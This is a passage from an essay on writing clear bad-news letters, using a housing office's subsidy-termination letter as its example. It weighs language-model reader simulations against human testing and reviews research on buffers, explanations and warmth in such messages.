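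The researchers then wrote ten fictional biographies in four versions each: an easy one, a harder one, one that repeated the key facts and one padded with irrelevant details. A hundred people each read one text and answered ten questions without looking back. For random pairs of texts, the researchers checked whether each simulator and the people did worse on the same one. The best simulator, a small 2024 model (Llama 3 8B Instruct) with the four-note limit, agreed with people about 65% of the time. Without the limit, it agreed 47% of the time, slightly below chance.

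The 65% is hard to interpret. With a hundred readers spread over 40 texts, each text had only two or three readers, so luck must have affected the human ranking, and even a perfect simulator would have disagreed with it sometimes. Also, only 60 of the 780 possible pairs (8%) compare two versions of the same biography. The office would be comparing two versions of the same letter, and this result is weak evidence of how well a simulator does that.

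### What would justify replacing people

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for using a model's answers as if they came from people.

The first is that the model hasn't trained on the texts under test, or on others from the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, good results on familiar texts may not carry over to new ones. An office usually can't verify this, since the makers of the largest models rarely publish their training data. It could instead list all its letter templates, test a random selection on people, and use the results to estimate how well the model predicts readers' answers across the whole list.

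The second, stricter condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but the resulting estimate was off by about 30%.

Softened letters are likely to break this second condition. Here are some invented results for the question "What will happen if you do nothing?"

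| Readers who answer correctly | Soft version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 75% |
| Stand-in that is 20 points too good on both | 50% | 95% |
| Stand-in that decodes euphemisms | 90% | 85% |

The first stand-in's scores are wrong for both letters, but the 45-point difference between them is right, so the office would still choose the better letter. The second scores far too high on the soft letter and misses a few details in the longer, plainer one, so the office would choose the wrong letter. Running the second stand-in another thousand times would only make the office more confident in that choice.

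As Hullman and colleagues observe, anyone who could be sure that the second condition held would no longer need the simulation. They recommend combining the two kinds of data instead. In its simplest form, the correction is:

Corrected result = people's score − (stand-ins' score on the same cases − stand-ins' score on a larger set of similar cases)

For example, suppose 60% of human readers answer correctly, stand-ins matched to those readers score 90%, and stand-ins matched to a much larger group of tenants score 88%. The corrected estimate for the larger group is 60 − (90 − 88) = 58%. The subtraction cancels out the stand-ins' inflated scores, leaving only their evidence that the larger group finds the letter slightly harder.

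This method is sound but doesn't greatly reduce the number of human readers needed. In one study that the paper cites, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision by at most as much as adding 1,275 human decisions, or about 13% more. At that rate, an office that tested a letter on 20 people would get the precision of testing it on about 23.

### Choosing what to test on people

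Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using simulations to decide what to test on people. The housing office could use stand-ins this way to find the question readers are most likely to get wrong, or to narrow a list of drafts.

Suppose it wants to find the weak point in Draft B. It could proceed as follows:

1. Give the stand-in the role card and the six questions *without* the letter. If it says that the subsidy will stop, the card or the questions have given away the news. A human reader would remember these questions when the letter arrived, but each new run of the model starts afresh.
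2. Give an unrestricted model the letter and the questions. Fix any critical fact that it can't find.
3. Run several different models with a memory limit and an "I do not know" option, and count the wrong answers to each question.
4. Take the two or three questions with the most failures to human readers.

In step 2, every stand-in should fall short on question 5, because Draft B gives no address for the hearings office. The office can add the address before testing the draft on people. Stand-ins tend to understand more than human readers do, so if they can't find a fact, people probably can't either. A pass is much weaker evidence that people will find the fact, so the human test should still cover every critical fact.

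If question 6, about an appeal that arrives on 2 March, then produces the most wrong answers in step 3, the office could rewrite the paragraph on deadlines and spend most of its interview time on it. It makes sense to include more than one question in the interviews, because simulated difficulty only roughly predicts real difficulty. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that simulated students predicted the difficulty of maths problems better than a model asked to estimate it directly. But *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.35 with real difficulty in an earlier study of a database course.

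The same caution applies to ranking drafts. If a stand-in picks the better of two drafts 65% of the time and the office tests only that pick, it will discard the better draft about a third of the time. With two drafts, the office should test both on people. Stand-ins are more useful when it has eight versions of a paragraph and can test only three.

The office should also be suspicious of a model's clear preference between two decent drafts. Hullman and colleagues describe a large replication in which models produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the original human studies had found none.

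### What calibration data an office would need

To calibrate its stand-ins, the housing office would need human answers to the same questions about the same kind of letter. It should collect these from tenants, including some who struggle with official letters, and record each answer as correct, wrong or "I do not know". The letters should include soft and plain versions of the same decision, so the office can check whether its stand-ins overestimate how well tenants understand the soft ones. As with an extractor, the office should keep some letters out of the tuning to test the result.

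Calibration takes many readers. With 20 people per letter, the share who fail a question has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. With 100 people, it is about 10. Testing ten letters with 100 readers each would take 1,000 readings, far more than testing one letter properly. Calibration is therefore realistic only for a large agency or for several offices that share their results. Answers from follow-up calls to real recipients would be especially valuable.

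Reusing someone else's calibration would take less work, but there is good reason to doubt it would transfer. In one of their memory experiments, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 examples of how people had performed. Examples from the same task made its results more like people's, but examples from a different memory task barely helped.

School texts and news articles are also written to inform, and people get questions about them wrong mainly because the text is long, the vocabulary is hard or they have forgotten a detail. A simulator tuned on those errors learns to forget details, but readers of Draft A could remember every word and still be misled by taking "may be changing" at face value.

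The readers differ too. The pupils in Norway chose their texts from pairs they were offered, and the American undergraduates had no personal stake in the research they read about. Reyes didn't choose her letter, may be frightened by it, and knows things about her own case that affect how she reads it. Neither dataset shows how fear affects reading.

The stand-in's calibration may not hold if the supplier replaces the model with a more capable one, which may understand more of the letters that confuse people. The office should keep a few letters with known results from human readers and run them through the model again after every update.

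## Whether complete information makes a message less kind

An office might accept every check so far and still object that a draft that passes them will hurt the reader more. Dana Reyes would learn from the second sentence of Draft B that she is losing $640 a month, while Draft A would barely upset her.

Some evidence supports the objection. Patients in the heart-failure study were more distressed by the plain term than by a euphemism. A reader may also need a moment to prepare, and someone who is furious by line two may not take in the deadline in line eight. Some people don't want every detail at once. Jablin and Krone (1984) reported that the overwhelming majority of business-writing experts wanted rejection letters to open with a buffer of a paragraph or two.

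### Buffers

*Delivering bad news?* (Christensen, 2017) describes an experiment in which the linguist Alan Manning and his colleague Nicole Amare gave 145 people a range of bad-news scenarios, each with two ways of breaking the news. Participants judged how clear, considerate, direct, efficient, honest, specific and reasonable each version was, and said which of these qualities they valued most. They mostly chose clarity and directness rather than considerateness.

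Manning makes an exception for news about a relationship, which for him includes being fired. He thinks announcing such news immediately may be too abrupt, but that "we need to talk" is enough of a buffer because it gives the listener a couple of seconds to see what is coming. He would use no buffer for physical facts, such as a fire or cancer, and a longer one for news that challenges someone's beliefs or identity. Losing a subsidy seems closest to losing a job. Draft B's "We are sorry to send you hard news" is about as long as the buffer Manning suggests for relationship news, whereas Draft A has three sentences before its news.

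Kitty Locker of Ohio State University tested buffers in refusal letters. According to the university's *Up-Front Rejection The Best Policy For Most Refusal Letters* (1999), 886 students judged a furniture store's refusal of credit and 663 others judged a rejection from graduate school. Some letters opened with a buffer and others with the refusal. Locker advised against buffers, which she thought might annoy many readers. Surprise mattered more, since students who had not expected the refusal reacted worst. In the graduate-school experiment, rejection also hurt more when the reader had few other options.

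Reyes is likely to be surprised and may have no other help with her rent, so Draft B will probably hurt however it opens. But Draft A only postpones the surprise until the March payment fails to arrive, when she has at most a few days left to appeal.

Locker was studying goodwill, which is different from informing people. For example, she advised giving a reason when it makes the sender look good. An office that followed this advice might leave out the unchecked data match.

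Senders may also misjudge what readers want. *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* (Association for Psychological Science) reports experiments by Angela Legg and Kate Sweeny on messages containing both good and bad news. The students receiving the news overwhelmingly wanted the bad part first, but those delivering it preferred to start with the good. *Good News or Bad News* (Newman, 2013) adds that the best order depends on what the recipient is supposed to do, so a preference alone can't determine how to write a letter with a deadline.

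### Explanation before the decision

Dutch-language researchers Frank Jansen and Daniel Janssen found support for a different kind of delay, in which the explanation comes before the decision. In *Explanation first* (2011), they tested insurance denials and job rejections as letters, then other bad news as emails. When the explanation came first, readers rated the text as easier to understand and more agreeable, and its writer as more competent and empathic. They were also more inclined to comply with the decision.

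The pair's later study, *Effects of Directness in Bad-News E-Mails and Voice Mails*, found the same preference in emails but not in voicemails. The sample was more than 1,100 people aged 15 to 77, according to *Bad News Is Worse through Email* in strategy+business. The news was moderately bad, such as a television beyond repair or a missed promotion. The researchers left out deaths and dismissals because they thought no one would realistically announce them by email or voicemail.

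These results can be consistent with Locker's. A buffer delays the news with sentences that tell the reader nothing, but an explanation delays it with facts she needs. Draft B could open this way:

> Our eligibility unit counted your income as $3,410 a month. The limit for a household of three is $3,200, so your rent subsidy of $640 a month will end on 1 March.

This version keeps every fact and still states the decision in its second sentence. However, the readers rated comprehensibility themselves, and their willingness to comply is a doubtful benefit when a decision is wrong and the recipient, like Reyes, needs to dispute it.

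### Adding reasons to a refusal

The most direct test of the objection is to add information to a refusal and see whether it seems less kind. Janssen and Jansen (2013), in *Quantity versus quality*, asked 175 Dutch adults to imagine that an insurer had refused their claim for a laptop stolen in Sri Lanka. One letter gave only the decision, and the others followed it with one, two or three reasons. Strong reasons relied on a policy term that clearly applied, such as a one-year limit on claims. Weak reasons were open to dispute, such as the reader having left the laptop unattended by a pool.

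| Average rating | No reasons | Weak reasons | Strong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 5.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Friendliness (out of 7) | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Empathy (out of 7) | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Persuasiveness (out of 7) | 2.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The letters with reasons seemed kinder than the bare refusal, although when the reasons were weak, the differences in friendliness and empathy were not statistically significant. Giving three reasons instead of one made no significant difference to either rating overall. So a letter that tells Reyes about both the missing form and the income needn't seem colder than one that mentions only the form. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, giving reasons was the only positive politeness strategy tested that improved readers' opinions of such letters.

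Each letter had only 25 readers, many of them commuters on a train, and none had really lost a laptop. One of the weak reasons also resembles Reyes's situation. In it, the insurer put the laptop's price at €678.30, but the reader had claimed €1,475.69. Reyes will see a figure she knows is wrong, and it may well make her angry.

### Acceptance and tested understanding

All of these results are ratings, but *Sprekende uitspraken*, a Dutch doctoral thesis by Van der Bruggen, also tested what readers had understood. In two experiments, 407 people without legal training read one of two court rulings. One was about a minister who had claimed his morning coat as a work expense, and the other was about a car owner who was billed because her son-in-law had left a parking garage without paying. Readers then marked statements about the ruling as true or false from memory and rated how far they accepted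 the decision.

Some versions included an extra explanation of the legal rules. It raised scores for deeper understanding, which required connecting different passages, from 5.19 to 6.15 out of 10 in one experiment and from 6.50 to 7.24 in the other. It had no detectable effect on acceptance of the decision. But the readers were bystanders, and both rulings favoured the ordinary person over the tax office or the parking company, so they weren't really bad news. Van der Bruggen also didn't measure kindness.

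Moving the conclusion to the beginning didn't help. In the parking case, it lowered scores for deeper understanding from 7.28 to 6.43. Two follow-up experiments with 205 readers repeated the main conclusion at the end, and the disadvantage disappeared. Van der Bruggen suggests that readers couldn't make sense of the conclusion without knowing the rules of evidence. "Your rent subsidy will end on 1 March" doesn't need that background, so the result is a weak argument against putting Reyes's news first. Repeating the end date beside the appeal instructions, as Draft B does, is an easy precaution.

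Simpler language also increased acceptance, but the increase followed how clear readers felt the ruling was rather than how well they did on the test. This is a concern for anyone who judges letters by readers' reactions.

### Warmth in messages by language models

Language models can easily sound kind. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave GPT-4 Turbo's replies an average empathy score of 4.18, compared with 3.71 for people's replies. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of emotional support after verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after reading models' replies (5.43) than human experts' (4.15). These ratings concern emotional support, so they don't show whether a warm message from a model would also include a deadline.

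Earlier research suggested that training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained models on the same conversations with the tone either unchanged or made warmer. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 14 percentage points on a maths test after training on the unchanged version and gained two after training on the warmer one. It lost nine points on a truthfulness test in both cases. The researchers attribute most of the losses to training data that didn't match the tests.

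The instruction given to the model also matters. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62% when it was told to be warm throughout. It did best when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, and an office could give its drafting model that same instruction. But the models tested were older and small, and they were answering quiz questions rather than writing letters.

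### When people prefer indirect news

Martina, Kustanti and colleagues interviewed 16 patients and 15 family caregivers in Jakarta and Yogyakarta for *Advance care planning for patients with cancer and family caregivers in Indonesia* (2022), and many of them found direct words blunt. One woman with cervical cancer praised a doctor who didn't call her disease malignant and told her only that the next hospital might give her chemotherapy or radiation, so she still learned what might happen next.

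Many patients nevertheless wanted to know their diagnosis and treatment options. A 62-year-old woman with breast cancer said she had to know so that she wouldn't depend on her children. The information patients most often considered unnecessary was an estimate of how long they would live. One woman with leukaemia wanted any such estimate to go to her family, who could decide whether to tell her. The researchers interviewed only patients who already knew they had cancer, so the study can't show what patients whose families had hidden the diagnosis would have wanted.

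For *Culturally Informed Communication of Neonatal Death in Chinese Neonatal Intensive Care Units*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 doctors and nurses in Yangzhou. The staff avoided the word "death" and broke the news in steps, from "critically ill" to a slim chance of survival to "not going to make it". In some of these steps, staff were reporting each stage of the illness as it came, not delaying the news. "Not going to make it" is hard to misread for anyone who knows the phrase, but "had found relief", which some staff also used, is easier to mistake.

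The researchers didn't ask parents what they had understood or wanted. Staff usually told the father first, partly because families asked them to and partly because they considered the mother too fragile. Nobody in the study could say whether the mothers agreed.

### What can wait, and who may pass it on

A sender can reasonably withhold a fact if the recipient has asked not to hear it yet and the delay won't harm her. SPIKES, a protocol for breaking bad news in cancer care, includes a step for finding out how much detail the patient wants. A patient who declines a survival estimate can usually ask for it next month, unless she has to choose a treatment before then.

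Reyes has much less time. Her last safe day to appeal may be 26 February, 24 days after the date on the letter. If the office sent a gentle warning first and the full letter a week later, she would have 17 days. Unless the office postpones all the dates by a week, the first message has to include the decision, the end date, both deadlines, the appeal route and the reasons, which she needs to decide whether to appeal. An explanation of how data matching works could go on a second page or be available on request.

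The office can ask Reyes in advance how much she wants to know, since it can't ask her while she reads a letter. Its yearly income form could offer a phone call before any decision letter and a copy of the letter for a relative of her choice. She should still receive her own letter unless she has authorised the relative to act for her. Relatives may hold news back out of love. One daughter in the Indonesian study said of the more detailed information, "My mother doesn't need to know." If a relative kept Reyes's letter from her, the deadline would still pass.

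### Softening that costs no information

Two sentences in Draft B only soften the news. They take up 28 of its 112 words, and the letter still includes all 12 facts.

| Device | In Draft B | When it starts to cost information |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and warning | "We are sorry to send you hard news." | When it grows into a paragraph that looks like a routine mailing |
| Acknowledgement | "We know how much your family relies on this help" | When it replaces the reasons |
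| Order | One short sentence, then the decision | When the reader could stop before reaching the decision |
| Offer of help | None | When it has no date, or seems to replace the appeal |

Softening a message can have a drawback even when it removes no facts. In the voicemail experiments of *Uw reservering is eh komen te vervallen* (2013), a hesitant "eh" improved listeners' view of how the speaker related to them, but made the speaker seem less professional. Repeated apologies in a letter might have the same effect.

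Draft B could add an offer of help after the appeal instructions, with a phone number:

> Our housing advisers can help you write your appeal. Please call them by Wednesday 24 February, so that there is time to send it before your payments stop.

Limaye found in *Buffers in Bad News Messages and Recipient Perceptions* that senders can promote goodwill by offering alternatives or solutions. Draft B already contains such an option, since Reyes can keep her payments for now by appealing in time.
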